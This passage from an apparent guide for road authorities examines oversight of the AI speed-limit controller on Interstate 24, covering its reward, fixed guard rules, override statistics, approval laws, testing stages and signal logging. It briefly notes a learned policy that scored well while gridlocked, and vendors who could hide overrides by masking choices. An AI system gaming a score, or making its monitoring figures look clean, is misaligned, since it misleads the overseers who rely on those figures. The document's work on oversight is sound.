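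The system covers 17 miles of motorway owned by the Tennessee Department of Transportation (TDOT). Its signs hang from 67 gantries spanning the road, 34 westbound towards Nashville and 33 eastbound, and it has chosen a speed limit for each gantry every 30 seconds since 8 March 2024. According to TDOT's report to its federal funder, *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025), Vanderbilt University led the AI work and developed the system with the Southwest Research Institute, and the engineering firm Arcadis manages corridor operations in TDOT's control centre.

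The speed limits are legally binding, so a driver can be fined for breaking a limit that no person chose. TDOT's slide presentation *I-24 SMART Corridor* (2023) calls them regulatory, not advisory, and NewsChannel 5's *Electronic signs go live on I-24 smart corridor indicating speed limit changes* warned viewers that they could get a ticket.

### Inputs, choices and reward

Every gantry uses a copy of the same trained policy. The policy has five inputs, according to *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based...* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Two are the average speed and the occupancy (the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor) at the gantry's own radar sensor. Two more are the same readings for the next gantry upstream. The fifth is the speed limit that the software has just chosen for the next gantry downstream. The readings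 are averages over 90 seconds and across all lanes. The policy gets no direct information about crashes, rain or roadworks.

The software sets the limit at each gantry to 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. It starts with the gantry furthest downstream and works upstream, so that each choice can take account of the one ahead.

The reward formula comes from *MARVEL* (2023), an earlier simulation study by the same group. It adds up three terms, each multiplied by a weight:

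- *Adaptability* (weight 0.2) is −10 if traffic is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything but 30.
- *Safety* (weight 0.3) rewards a gradual slowdown. If a sign's limit is more than 10 mph above the next one downstream, the term is −2 times the difference divided by 10. A 70 before a 50 therefore scores −4.
- *Mobility* (weight 0.5) rises with the measured speed *v*, up to 70 mph. The formula is (exp(*v*/70) − 1) / (exp(1) − 1), which gives 1 at 70 mph and about 0.38 at 35 mph.

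Mobility has the largest weight, but the terms have very different ranges. Mobility can add at most 0.5 to the total, while showing the wrong limit in a jam subtracts 2. Anyone approving a reward should therefore ask for worked examples as well as the weights, and should check what the reward leaves out. None of the three terms here counts crashes, so "safety" means a smooth sequence of signs, which the designers expect to reduce crashes.

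The *MARVEL* researchers chose the weights by searching for values that performed well in simulation. That is normal in machine learning, but the weights determine how much speed to trade for smoothness, which is a decision for a road authority. TDOT could still influence the result through the limits around the policy.

### The limits around the policy

*MARVEL* acknowledges that a penalty in the reward makes a bad choice less likely but doesn't rule it out. The deployed system therefore applies fixed rules to the policy's choices before they reach the signs. In the table, *d* is the limit chosen for the next sign downstream, *v* is the measured speed, and *f*(*v*) is the next multiple of ten above *v*. The examples list signs in the order a driver meets them.

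| Limit | Rule | Example | Who set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-down mask | Remove every choice above *d* + 10 before the policy chooses | The next sign shows 40, so the policy can't choose 60 or 70 | The national signal manual, according to the researchers |
| Speed matching, when the policy chooses 30 | Show the lower of *d* + 10 and *f*(*v*), but never less than 30 or more than 70 | Traffic moves at 52 and the next sign shows 50, so 30 becomes 60 | TDOT's control centre |
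| Speed matching, when the policy chooses 70 and occupancy is at or above a threshold | Show *f*(*v*), within the same range | Traffic moves at 43, so 70 becomes 50 | TDOT's control centre |
| Segment maximum | Show the lower of the chosen limit and the segment's maximum | The maximum is 55, so 70 becomes 55 | TDOT; control-centre operators can also set temporary maximums, for example for roadworks |
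| Bounce rule | If one sign is higher than both its neighbours, lower it to the higher neighbour | 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50 | Local design requirements |

In TM2.0's example, each speed sign showed a permissible limit, but together the signs formed a dangerous sequence. The step-down mask and the bounce rule solve most of this problem. A driver approaching a queue should see 60, 50, 40 and 30 on successive gantries. However, the rules do not limit how fast the signs can rise again after the queue, and they allow two or more high signs in a row between lower ones, such as 30, 60, 50, 40.

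Speed matching exists so that TDOT can explain the signs to drivers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it rules out strategies that might break up stop-and-go waves by showing limits well below the traffic's speed. TDOT gave up a possible gain in traffic flow so that drivers would understand the signs. A public body should make this kind of decision itself, and a written limit is a good place to record it.

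The speed-matching rule corrects the policy's choice only when it is 30 or 70, because the designers expected the largest mismatches at those limits. If the policy chose 60 for traffic crawling at 20, the rule would not correct it. The rule can also raise a limit, as in the example where 30 becomes 60. It uses the same radar reading as the policy, so a sensor that wrongly reported fast traffic would affect both.

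The reward and the speed-matching rule conflict at some speeds. When traffic moves at 33 mph, training penalises the policy for choosing anything but 30, while speed matching rounds 33 up and shows 40. Speed matching will therefore correct even a policy that has learned its task perfectly when traffic moves at between 30 and 35 mph.

Another gap arises because the software applies the segment maximum after the step-down check, and the published procedure doesn't repeat that check. A sign capped at 55 could therefore follow one showing 70, a drop of 15 mph. This may be acceptable where the permanent limit changes, because drivers meet such drops on ordinary roads, but an authority should know that its software allows it. The rules also don't limit how often a sign may change, although the 90-second averaging should reduce flicker.

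The last check takes place outside the AI software, in SmartWay CS, the traffic-management program in TDOT's control centre. SmartWay CS verifies that the learned system's limits break no constraint and then posts them. This is sensible because a bug in the AI software wouldn't necessarily disable the final check. An auditor should ask what rules SmartWay CS applies, how often it has rejected a limit, and what a sign shows after a rejection, since Zhang and colleagues don't report any of these.

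An auditor also needs the installed code, because published descriptions can differ. An earlier paper, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), gives the bounce rule with the *lower* neighbour instead of the higher one. Under that version, 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 30, 50, so the same gantry would show 30 instead of 50. The difference could be a correction, a change of design or a misprint. The developers have published the algorithm's code, which makes the question easier to settle than with most vendors.

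### Reading the override table

According to the 2025 paper's abstract, the learned policy operates "up to 98%" of the time, and safety guards override it the rest of the time. The figure comes from 34 million decisions between 8 March and 8 September 2024. The paper's full results, condensed in the table below, are more complicated. All numbers are average daily percentages of decisions.

| Direction and period | Policy's choice posted, all signs | Policy's choice posted, 70 mph signs only | Corrected by speed matching, 70 mph signs only | Corrected by bounce rule, 70 mph signs only |
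|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 81.3 | 98.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Westbound, morning peak | 78.4 | 93.0 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Eastbound, all day | 87.4 | 97.6 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Eastbound, afternoon peak | 84.4 | 86.5 | 11.7 | 1.8 |

The 98 per cent figure leaves out the gantries whose maximum is below 70. With them included, the westbound signs showed the policy's own choice 81.3 per cent of the time. The researchers reasonably report both figures, because they trained one policy for identical gantries with a maximum of 70. On an open road, the policy therefore chooses 70 everywhere. The fixed rule then lowers the signs that must show less, and these corrections are expected and mostly harmless.

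The excluded signs include six of the 34 westbound gantries, which have lower maximums. The two all-day westbound figures imply that those six displayed the policy's choice unchanged only about 1.5 per cent of the time. Saying that a learned policy controls all 67 gantries therefore overstates its role, because a fixed maximum determines what these six show for most of the day.

Time of day matters more for safety. At night, the right limit is nearly always the maximum, so a very simple program could choose it. These easy hours raise the daily average. In the eastbound afternoon peak, when queues form and a good warning is most useful, fixed rules corrected 13.5 per cent of decisions even without the lower-limit gantries, or roughly four signs at any moment. The figure varied between days, with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points.

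The step-down mask removes forbidden choices before the policy picks one, so Zhang and colleagues count the result as the policy's own, and the table doesn't list it as a correction. The table therefore doesn't show how often the policy would have broken the step-down rule without the mask. A vendor could report an override rate of zero by turning every guard into a mask. Kwesiga and colleagues' signal controller enforces its minimum greens with a mask, so they would never produce an override. Override rates from different products are therefore comparable only if both vendors count masked choices. To count them, the software has to log which limit the policy would have chosen without the mask.

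Sixty-seven gantries making a decision every 30 seconds should have produced about 35.5 million decisions in the six months, about 4 per cent more than the data set contains. Outages, maintenance or lost records could explain the gap, and an auditor would want to know which. The number of lower-limit gantries is also uncertain, because the 2025 paper gives six in each direction, while Zhang and colleagues' 2024 paper gives six westbound and four eastbound. Nobody outside the project can reproduce the eastbound figures without a list of the excluded gantries.

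### What a rising override rate means

A rising override rate shows that the policy's choices conflict with the fixed rules more often. The cause could be drift, a failing sensor or a bad update. It could equally be heavier traffic, since the rate was already higher at peak times, or a change in the rules.

Suppose operators cap five more westbound gantries at 55 for a summer of roadworks. If the rule corrects those signs about as often as it corrects the existing six, the westbound override rate will rise by about 13 percentage points, even though the policy hasn't changed. An authority that watched only the total might suspect the model, or might miss a real fault that started in the same week. Separate rates for each rule, gantry and time of day would avoid both mistakes. The size and direction of each correction matter too, because lowering 70 to 65 on an empty road and raising 30 to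 60 near a queue each count as one override.

A low or falling override rate can't show that the controller is safe. Someone may have loosened a rule, and the rules catch only problems their designers anticipated. In the westbound morning peak, the 70 mph signs displayed 93 per cent of the policy's choices unchanged, yet in a test on part of that road the signs failed to warn drivers of about one slow stretch in nine. The 2024 paper cites the low override rate as evidence that a policy trained in simulation copes well with real traffic. The rate supports a narrower conclusion, that the policy rarely breaks the speed-matching and bounce rules outside the peaks, but it doesn't show whether the policy chooses good limits.

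### Laws that ask for human approval

Limits can be checked automatically, but many people would also like a person to agree before an AI system acts on public infrastructure. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a design that staff can supervise and override, with oversight suited to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It doesn't require a traffic operator to approve each decision in advance.

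California considered a stricter rule in a bill, SB 833. Its last version, in CalMatters' *SB 833*, would have required a state agency using AI to operate critical infrastructure to have a person monitor the system in real time and review and approve "any plan or action" before it was carried out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 833* (2025), lists Caltrans' adaptive signals among the state's uses of AI in transport. The bill would not have covered city signals, because it applied only to state agencies.

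The bill let an agency review the system's actions periodically, instead of approving them in advance, if its oversight staff found that prior approval would be "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation. The real-time monitoring duty had no such exception. An earlier version of the bill had excused only existing systems that a pause would destabilise. In its analysis, the committee defended the broader wording as flexibility for each agency's circumstances.

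That flexibility would have left the agency a lot of discretion. The staff responsible for oversight would have decided whether the exception applied, without outside approval, and the bill didn't specify how often to conduct a periodic review. Its main check was an annual assessment of compliance, performance, safety, risks and the oversight arrangements themselves. The agency would have sent a summary of the assessment to the state's Department of Technology, and the committee's version exempted that summary from public-records requests.

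The Senate passed SB 833 by 37 votes to 0 in June 2025, but the Assembly's appropriations committee held it on 13 August 2026, so it did not become law. The committee had earlier estimated, in a cost analysis that CalMatters reproduces, that agencies might spend a total of tens of millions of dollars a year on oversight and assessments.

### Approving every decision

The Nashville system shows why such an exception is necessary. It decides on a speed limit for each of 67 gantries every 30 seconds, which adds up to 192,960 decisions a day. If a person spent five seconds on each, the work would take 268 hours a day. At least 12 people would have to be approving limits at all times, and in practice more would be needed because nobody can do this for eight hours without a break.

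Extra staff wouldn't solve the problem, because the decisions depend on each other. If a reviewer changed one sign from 50 to 30, the step-down rule would require lower limits upstream, and the software would have to recalculate choices that other reviewers might already have approved. A single reviewer working through all 67 signs in order would need more than five minutes, and by then the traffic would have changed.

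It would be more reasonable to require approval only for changes. This would sharply reduce the number of approvals, because most decisions late at night repeat the limit already on display. But changes cluster when a queue is forming, which is when a delay does the most harm. The policy responded to unexpected congestion in less than a minute on average, so waiting another minute for approval would at least double the response time. An authority could still require approval for rare changes that aren't urgent, such as closing a lane for planned works.

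TDOT already divides authority roughly along these lines. The learned speed limits are part of a larger decision-support system that, according to TDOT's slides, suggests corridor plans for operators to approve. These plans can divert motorway traffic and change signal timings on parallel roads, using diversion plans that TDOT prepared with local agencies. Operators have time to consider these decisions because they are rarer than speed-limit changes, and good reason to because they affect several cities.

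Official summaries can blur this division. In the workflow that Zhang and colleagues describe, SmartWay CS checks speed limits and posts them with no human step. But the US Department of Transportation's lessons page *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) describes the whole system as providing "recommended actions" to the control centre, including posting speed limits, so a reader could conclude that an operator approves every limit. An authority should therefore write down, for each function, whether the software acts or only recommends.

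### What people should approve instead

For a controller that acts every few seconds, people can approve the reward, the fixed limits and the installed version of the policy before it acts, then watch for alarms and take over when necessary. This way they control far more decisions than they could review one at a time. For instance, TDOT's speed-matching rule applies to every decision on the road, while an operator approving individual signs would get tired and apply the same preference unevenly.

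Whoever approves a limit has to understand what it allows. A manager who signs a page of formulas may not realise that the bounce rule allows two high signs in a row. The engineers should therefore illustrate each limit with a few sequences of signs, including some unpleasant ones that the rules would permit. The record should name the person who approved each limit and explain the choice. If someone later proposes relaxing speed matching to reduce stop-and-go traffic, the authority will know that it chose the rule so that drivers would understand the signs.

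Periodic review, the alternative in SB 833, helps find gaps in the limits, but random sampling is a poor way to find them. Reviewing 200 random decisions a day would take about 17 minutes, and if one decision in 100,000 were dangerous, the reviewer would see one about every 500 days. It makes more sense to review decisions where a rule made a large correction, a sign changed repeatedly, or a crash or complaint followed.

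### Whether supervisors stay alert

One objection is that people who supervise a system that usually works will stop paying attention. Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s support this concern. People watched a clock hand for rare double jumps and began to miss more of them after about half an hour. Article 14 mentions a related problem, automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

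This objection applies even more strongly to approving every decision. At the same assumed rate of one dangerous decision in 100,000, a reviewer spending five seconds on each would approve sound limits for about 139 hours, or more than 17 eight-hour shifts, between one dangerous limit and the next. By then, the reviewer would very likely have stopped reading the numbers. After a crash, the record of approvals could also mislead an investigator into thinking that a person had checked each limit.

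Operators also can't be relied on to notice problems without a prompt. Zhang and colleagues identified 546 episodes of unexpected congestion on the road between January and June 2024. The control centre recorded only 337 of them, and its records began on average more than nine minutes after the congestion did. This makes it doubtful that operators would spot one bad speed limit in time to correct it, although the figures don't measure attention directly, because operators may notice a jam before they record it and some jams need no record. Castro and Barbour report that the centre's technicians liked the system and found that it made their work more efficient, but this isn't evidence of how well they would notice its mistakes.

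Alarms can direct staff's attention to the right place. USDOT reports that even basic dashboards were very valuable on this project, and recommends introducing them early. Some control-centre staff also use the speed signs as an alarm. When limits drop at an unusual time or place, they check the nearby cameras for a crash. This helps, but it produces no alarm when the controller misses a queue, which is when staff most need one. At least some alarms should therefore come from data that the controller doesn't use, such as emergency calls or speeds reported by vehicles.

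An operator who notices a problem also needs a quick way to act. On Interstate 24, operators can set temporary maximum limits, and a maximum of 30 mph would force a sign down to 30 whatever the policy chose. But if the policy were stuck at 30 on an empty road, raising the maximum would not raise the displayed limit, and neither paper describes a manual control that would. The older rule-based algorithm, which the researchers kept running in the background for comparison, would be a natural fallback because it could take over all 67 signs at once, while no operator could set that many by hand as fast as traffic changes.

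The limits on the controller should still apply after a person takes over. An operator responding to a crash might cap one gantry at 30 and leave the one before it at 70, which is the sudden drop the step-down mask is meant to prevent. The mask can't stop this, because the software applies maximums after the mask. SmartWay CS could stop it if its final check includes the step-down rule, since every speed limit passes through SmartWay CS before reaching a sign.

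## Testing the controller before use and after each update

An authority has to test the controller to find out how it will behave in traffic, since the approved limits only define what it is allowed to do. The safest order is to test it in simulation first, then with real data while another controller runs the signals, and only then to put it in charge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text, recommends this kind of sequence for safety-critical systems in general, with full operation only after the operator has tested monitoring and rollback (the return to an earlier version).

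### Six tests

Each test needs a pass criterion and a stopping rule, and the authority should write both down before it sees any results. The numbers below are suggestions for a signal controller. Stopping any of the first four tests means returning the controller to the vendor. Stopping either of the last two also means switching the junction to the fallback plan.

| Test | Pass criterion | Stopping rule |
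|---|---|---|
| Simulation, from light traffic to overload, with detector faults | No wait exceeds the approved maximum; delay is below that of well-tuned actuated control; under a fault, the controller does no worse than the fallback plan or switches to it | A queue keeps growing at a demand the fallback plan can serve |
| Replay of recorded data, including crash and snow days | Every decision stays within the limits; two replays of one recording give identical decisions | Two replays differ and nobody can explain why |
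| Open-loop test on live data | Over four weeks, 99.9 per cent of decisions arrive on time and none breaks a limit | Any breach; after a correction, the four weeks start again |
| Acceptance test with the control-centre software | Every checklist item works, including manual takeover, a lost data link and rollback | Any safety item fails |
| Limited live operation at one junction, with staff watching | Four weeks with every group's waits inside the agreed thresholds | A wait above the maximum, a queue into the next junction, or lost detector data |
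| Full operation, a few junctions at a time | The same thresholds hold after each step and in each season | The same events at any junction; if one fault appears at two junctions, all of them return to the fallback plan |

Simulation is the only test in which an authority can safely overload a junction or switch off half its detectors, but it can't predict how many people will be hurt. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used the simulator SUMO, in which cars never collide because the software turns would-be crashes into emergency stops. The study instead counted near misses, moments when a car would hit the one in front within 1.5 seconds if neither changed speed. The count leaves out cars crossing each other's path, and the simulation had no pedestrians.

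A badly chosen criterion can reward the wrong behaviour. Al Rafi and colleagues first scored fairness by combining queue length with the difference in the number of vehicles served on each approach. In gridlock no approach gets served, so the difference is close to zero. As a result, a gridlocked policy scored better than a fair one. They fixed this by adding waiting time to the score. An authority that wants equal treatment should pair any measure of equality with a maximum wait.

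Replay feeds recorded detector data to the controller, so engineers can choose the worst days in the archive and run them again after every change. Zhang and colleagues published a recorded morning peak from Interstate 24 with the inputs and outputs of each step, so an outsider can check that the code reproduces the speed limits. An authority should withhold some recorded days from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the controller to them.

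The open-loop test adds the late, missing and strange readings that a tidy archive may lack. But in both replay and open-loop tests, the traffic responds to whichever controller is in charge. Suppose the new controller would end the main road's green after 20 seconds, but the old one holds it for 40. The side-road queue keeps growing for the extra 20 seconds, so the new controller next receives a queue that its own choice would have started to clear. After that first disagreement, the log records the new controller's responses to a situation it might never have created. This matters less for speed limits if few drivers obey the signs, so a signal controller needs the limited live stage more than a speed-limit controller does.

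The acceptance test mostly checks the connections between the policy and the rest of the control system. A policy can pass every earlier test and still fail this one if, for example, the control centre sends a zero when a detector reading is missing. Engineers can do part of this testing earlier by running the real control software inside the simulator. *First steps towards real-world traffic signal control optimisation by reinforcement learning* (2024) describes such a set-up for Ingolstadt in Germany, in which the simulated junctions run the same control logic as the real ones.

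Even a four-week live trial can miss rare problems. If a dangerous queue forms at a junction on one day in a hundred, there is about a 75 per cent chance that none will form during the trial. Four weeks is also far too short to judge the controller's effect on crashes.

### How the Interstate 24 developers tested

The Vanderbilt team trained eight copies of its policy on a simulated seven-mile stretch with one busy on-ramp. Each run lasted two hours, with heavy traffic in the first hour to build a queue and half as much in the second to let it clear. The team then tested the policy on a simulated 17-mile stretch with 34 gantries, several bottlenecks and different rates of driver compliance. Using a longer and different road for the test was a good choice, but the simulation covered only the westbound side. The policy later went live in both directions, and at the gantries with a 70 mph maximum,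 the fixed rules have corrected it most often in the eastbound afternoon peak. Heavier congestion may fully explain this, which the team could have checked easily before launch by simulating the eastbound side.

From 1 January to 8 March 2024, the policy ran in open loop on live data. Zhang and colleagues report using the results to refine the algorithm until its behaviour satisfied them, but they give no numerical threshold. Refining is a sensible use of the test, but data used for corrections is weak evidence that the corrected version works, because the developers have already fixed the problems that happened to appear in it. The last few weeks of the test should run on a version that nobody changes.

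The policy took over all 67 gantries on 8 March, and the developers describe no smaller live trial before that. It could have gone live in one direction of travel first, though a trial on scattered gantries would have been awkward because each choice depends on the next sign downstream.

Later releases pass through five software environments. Vanderbilt has three (development, testing and a mirror of the live system), and TDOT has two (demonstration and production). A new version first runs for about a month in Vanderbilt's testing environment, on live data, while the team watches its behaviour. It then enters user acceptance testing, where it is connected to SmartWay CS, the control-centre software, and must pass a checklist of responses and behaviours before it goes into production. The mirror helps Vanderbilt find faults after installation. By December 2024, 16 releases had gone through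 this process, some with changes to the speed-limit algorithm and others with new functions or data feeds.

The developers ran the simulations, the open-loop test and the month of pre-release testing. The name "user acceptance" suggests that TDOT, as the user, took part in the checklist stage, but Zhang and colleagues don't say who worked through the list or who could reject a release. They say the stage was meant to ensure compatibility. So the people who built the policy also judged whether it chose good speed limits, and they mention no outside evaluator. An authority without machine-learning staff could still run the replay test itself, because it needs only recorded data, a copy of the software and the written limits.

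The result of a test can depend heavily on the data used to judge it. On 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, the system appeared to warn drivers of 98.0 per cent of slow stretches when researchers used the same roadside radar that feeds the policy, but only 88.6 per cent when they used detailed camera tracking of the traffic. If the controller's sensors miss a queue, a test that relies on the same sensors will miss it too, so an open-loop test should use at least some sensors that the controller doesn't.

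### Why simulation results may not carry over

In a 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues measured how much their simulation differed from real traffic. They took 1,000 observations from each of ten simulated runs and ten real rush hours, and compared the sets using the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one would have to move the values in one set to turn it into the other. The simulated runs were nearly alike, the real days differed more from each other, and the distance between simulation and road was larger still. One known difference is that the sensors updated every minute in training but every 30 seconds on the road. Driver compliance may also have differed. The team set it at 5 per cent in training because it expected few drivers to obey, though the effective rate is higher because cars that obey also slow those behind them. The measured gap means that the simulated results describe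 somewhat different conditions from those on the road, but it doesn't prove that the policy works badly.

Traffic demand can also differ from the demand used in training. Kwesiga and colleagues trained one model on a single pattern of trips through their invented junction, pattern A, and another on patterns A, B and C. They tested both on three new patterns against an actuated controller retimed for each. On pattern D, the least like A, the first model delayed eastbound traffic more than the actuated controller did. The second did better than the actuated controller on most movements, but slightly worse on two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour. The reward adds up delay over all vehicles, so delays on a turn with few vehicles have little effect on it.

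The test was easier for the second model than it looks, because that model had already trained on B, which is closer to D than A is. On the study's scale, where 0 means identical, D is 0.349 from B and 0.603 from A. Some of the second model's advantage may come from that resemblance rather than from varied training as such. An authority should therefore choose test patterns by their distance from the *nearest* training pattern. It should also test the controller with broken detectors, which this study left for future work.

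Traffic detectors often fail. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway loops in which a quarter reported no data. In their own benchmark, they train controllers in one simulator and move them to a second, which represents real roads. They tried 33 kinds of mismatch between the two on ten road networks, and every type made the controllers perform worse. The table gives average travel times in seconds for one of their learned controllers when vehicle counts contain random errors with standard deviations of 5 and 20.

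| Network | Learned, in training simulator | Learned, errors of 5 | Learned, errors of 20 | Fixed-time plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne, one junction | 42 | 56 | 63 | 114 |
| Tempe, one junction | 143 | 163 | 227 | 198 |
| Bullhead City, one junction | 118 | 1,107 | 1,285 | 183 |
| Ingolstadt, seven junctions | 64 | 334 | 497 | 107 |

The basic fixed-time plan gives each phase 30 seconds, so detector errors can't affect it. The learned controller was slower than this plan in three of the ten networks with detector errors of only 3, and in seven with errors of 20. The same errors did little harm in Cologne but caused near-gridlock in Bullhead City, so a vendor's good result in one city is poor evidence that the controller will do well in another.

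Delayed signal changes reduced performance even more than bad counts. In the benchmark, the second simulator carried out each command 20 to 60 seconds late, as can happen where a countdown display has to finish first. Controllers that predicted the traffic at the moment of the change recovered most of the loss. No remedy for the sensor problems worked everywhere. Training on randomly degraded readings, meant to make controllers more robust, restored performance on some networks but can make a controller worse at a particular junction. At a single junction in Ingolstadt, it raised travel time from 40 to 108 seconds with errors of 3.

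The benchmark is limited because its street is also a simulation, each result comes from a single training run, and it leaves out pedestrians. Kwesiga and colleagues also left out pedestrians, and Chen and colleagues noted in 2022 that most simulations give every car the same size and free-flow speed. An authority can test the written rules for pedestrians directly by simulating a button press at every point in the cycle, at every level of demand, and recording the longest wait. However, people who give up waiting and cross on red can be observed only in live operation.

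The label "real-world" doesn't show how realistic a simulation is. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reports 4.9 to 19.9 per cent less delay than actuated control in Coral Gables, Florida, but the figures come from a simulation calibrated with the city's data. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) acknowledges that its model of a junction in Kuwait uses real hourly traffic counts and the real layout but keeps the simulator's defaults for several other parameters, and that nobody compared simulated queues with real ones. An authority should ask the vendor to simulate the existing signals first, because a model that can't reproduce today's queues provides little evidence of how a new controller would perform.

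A controller trained in simulation can still work on real roads. Before a trial in the German town of Lemgo, a researcher quoted in Fraunhofer's *traffic lights controlled using artificial intelligence* warned that the simulated traffic was not an exact copy of reality and that the controller would need adjusting. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, the institute behind the trial, later reported that travel times fell by around 10 per cent.

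### Which tests an update should repeat

An update can undo the evidence from earlier tests, so the authority needs to know what changed as well as when. The contract can require the vendor to give notice, and the authority can then decide which tests to repeat:

| Change | Example | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | A new speed-matching rule or a longer minimum green | Simulation, replay, acceptance, a short limited live trial |
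| Sensor | A camera replaces a loop | Simulation with the new sensor's errors, open loop, acceptance, limited live operation |
| Software | A new data link, with the same model and limits | Replay with identical decisions, a short open-loop test, acceptance |
| Model weights (the trained parameters) | Retraining on recent traffic | All six |

Changing the limits can alter the policy's behaviour even if its weights stay the same. On Interstate 24, the software applies speed matching at one gantry and passes the corrected limit upstream, where it becomes an input to the next decision. A new speed-matching rule could therefore change choices at several gantries in a row. A temporary maximum that an operator sets for roadworks needs no new test if the original tests covered that range.

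Changing the sensors can worsen traffic even if the controller stays the same. In the Tempe simulation by Al Rafi and colleagues, average travel time rose from 143 to 665 seconds when the detectors covered only the last 20 metres before the stop line, a realistic range for loops. With a controller trained on randomly degraded readings, it was only about 158 seconds. Recordings from the old sensor can't show whether a new one is good enough, so the authority should run both side by side for a few weeks and compare the decisions the controller would make with each.

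Replay is an unusually clear test of a pure software change, because the old and new versions should make exactly the same decisions from the same recording. If they don't, the authority should treat the update as a change of model until someone finds the cause. The short open-loop test is for faults that take time to appear, such as a program that slows down after several days.

Under TDOT's system, every release goes through the same process, which avoids arguments about categories but takes about a month each time. An urgent security fix can't wait that long. It could go live after replay and the acceptance checklist, which might take a day, with the previous version kept ready during the remaining tests.

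The version number has to cover the limits, sensor settings and configuration as well as the model. Each of the five Interstate 24 environments has its own configuration file. This is normal practice, but it means a version could pass in one environment and run with different settings in another. Comparing digital fingerprints of the model and of every setting that should match between environments would catch this. Rollback should restore the model and all its settings together, because nobody has tested an old model with new limits.

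### Controllers that keep learning

Some controllers could continue training after installation, and the Ingolstadt design allows for this. Street traffic is the only source of training data with no simulation gap, and a policy that keeps learning could adapt to changes in demand. But a controller that retrained itself every night would be 28 versions further on by the end of a four-week open-loop test, so the results would describe a policy no longer in use. An authority that approves the retraining procedure in advance can test each version overnight using simulation and replay, but it can't test each one on weeks of live data.

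Learning by trial and error is also riskier on the street than in simulation, because a bad try at a real junction can leave someone waiting at a red light for no reason.

Letting a controller keep learning in service is easier to defend when the learned part has little freedom. In Ingolstadt, the learned part would set only the earliest and latest moment for each phase change, within ranges fixed by engineers, and the ordinary local controller would decide when to switch. An authority could then test the ends of those ranges instead of every version. Each phase change has three extreme settings (both times at the early end, both at the late end, or the earliest time at the early end and the latest at the late end), so a junction with four phase changes has 81 combinations, few enough to simulate. Simulating these wouldn't cover a policy that jumps between extremes from one cycle to the next,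 so the test should include some jumps.

A controller that chooses every green light directly has no such short list, and the authority should insist on freezing it between releases. The vendor can keep collecting data and training a copy, which runs in open loop beside the live version until it passes testing. The drawback is that the live policy relies on older data. With a release every three months and a month of testing, its newest training data would be between one and four months old. That seems tolerable if the training data covers a full year of seasons, and if staff can switch to the fallback plan when a new road or a long closure suddenly changes the traffic. A daily fingerprint check would confirm that the running model is still the one the authority approved.

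## Monitoring the controller in daily operation

A fingerprint check confirms which model is running, but it can't show how that model's decisions affect people at the junction. Many American signal controllers already keep a detailed log that can help show this. The log records what the signals did but very little about why, so an authority with a learned controller needs a second log.

### From log lines to a measure

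Controllers have recorded detector and signal changes since the 1970s, but researchers only began to analyse the records in the early 2000s, according to the National Academies' *Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026). Manufacturers started building data loggers into controllers in 2006, and Utah's transport department later developed open-source software that turns the logs into charts and alerts. Engineers call the statistics calculated from these logs Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures (ATSPM). By 2016, every major manufacturer in the US offered at least one model with a data logger, according to FHWA's *A Methodology and Case Study*.

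Each line of the log has a time to the nearest tenth of a second, an event code, and a parameter such as a phase or detector number. Sturdevant, Overman and colleagues defined the codes with three manufacturers in *Indiana Traffic Signal Hi Resolution Data Logger Enumerations* (2012). The extract below uses their codes with invented times. Phase 4 serves a side road and the pedestrian crossing over the main road, and detector 12 is at the side road's stop line.

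| Time | Code | Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:14:10.2 | 45 | 4 | A pedestrian asks to cross |
| 08:14:31.7 | 82 | 12 | A car stops on the detector |
| 08:15:20.0 | 21 | 4 | The walk signal starts |
| 08:15:20.0 | 1 | 4 | The side road's green starts |
| 08:15:24.0 | 81 | 12 | The detector is clear |
| 08:15:25.0 | 82 | 12 | Another car covers it |
| 08:15:31.0 | 81 | 12 | The detector is clear |
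| 08:15:32.0 | 82 | 12 | Another car covers it, and the detector stays on |
| 08:15:40.0 | 8 | 4 | Yellow starts |
| 08:15:43.5 | 10 | 4 | Red starts |

The waits are simple subtractions. The pedestrian waited 69.8 seconds for the walk signal, and the first car waited 48.3 seconds for a green.

Detecting a split failure, a green too short to clear the waiting vehicles, takes two more steps. The software first calculates the green occupancy ratio, the share of the green during which a vehicle covers the detector. Here the green lasted 20 seconds and the detector was clear for 2 of them, so the ratio is 18 ÷ 20, or 0.90. The software then calculates the same share for the first five seconds of red. A vehicle covered the detector throughout, so this ratio is 5 ÷ 5, or 1.00. Engineers commonly count a split failure when both ratios are above about 0.80. This green counts as one because cars used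 nearly all of it and at least one was still waiting when it ended.

Two programs can calculate different results from the same log. The Transportation Pooled Fund, through which American states share the cost of research, notes that discrepancies in the calculations have appeared as more organisations adopt the measures. Detector settings also affect the results, because the log records a detector's changes only after the controller has applied any programmed delay or extension. An engineer who lengthens the extension can therefore add split failures to the results even when traffic hasn't changed. The contract should specify the formulas and these settings as well as the thresholds.

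### The log a learned controller needs

The 2012 list has no code for the controller's proposed action, a safety guard's correction or the model version. Code 41 records that something held a phase, but the cause could be coordination, an approaching emergency vehicle or external logic. Li, Hainen and colleagues (2019) published the current version of the list under the same title, with minor changes in 2020. An authority should ask the vendor for a separate decision log with one record for every decision, whether or not it changed the lights.

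Here is such a record from the same invented morning, six seconds before the side road got its green:

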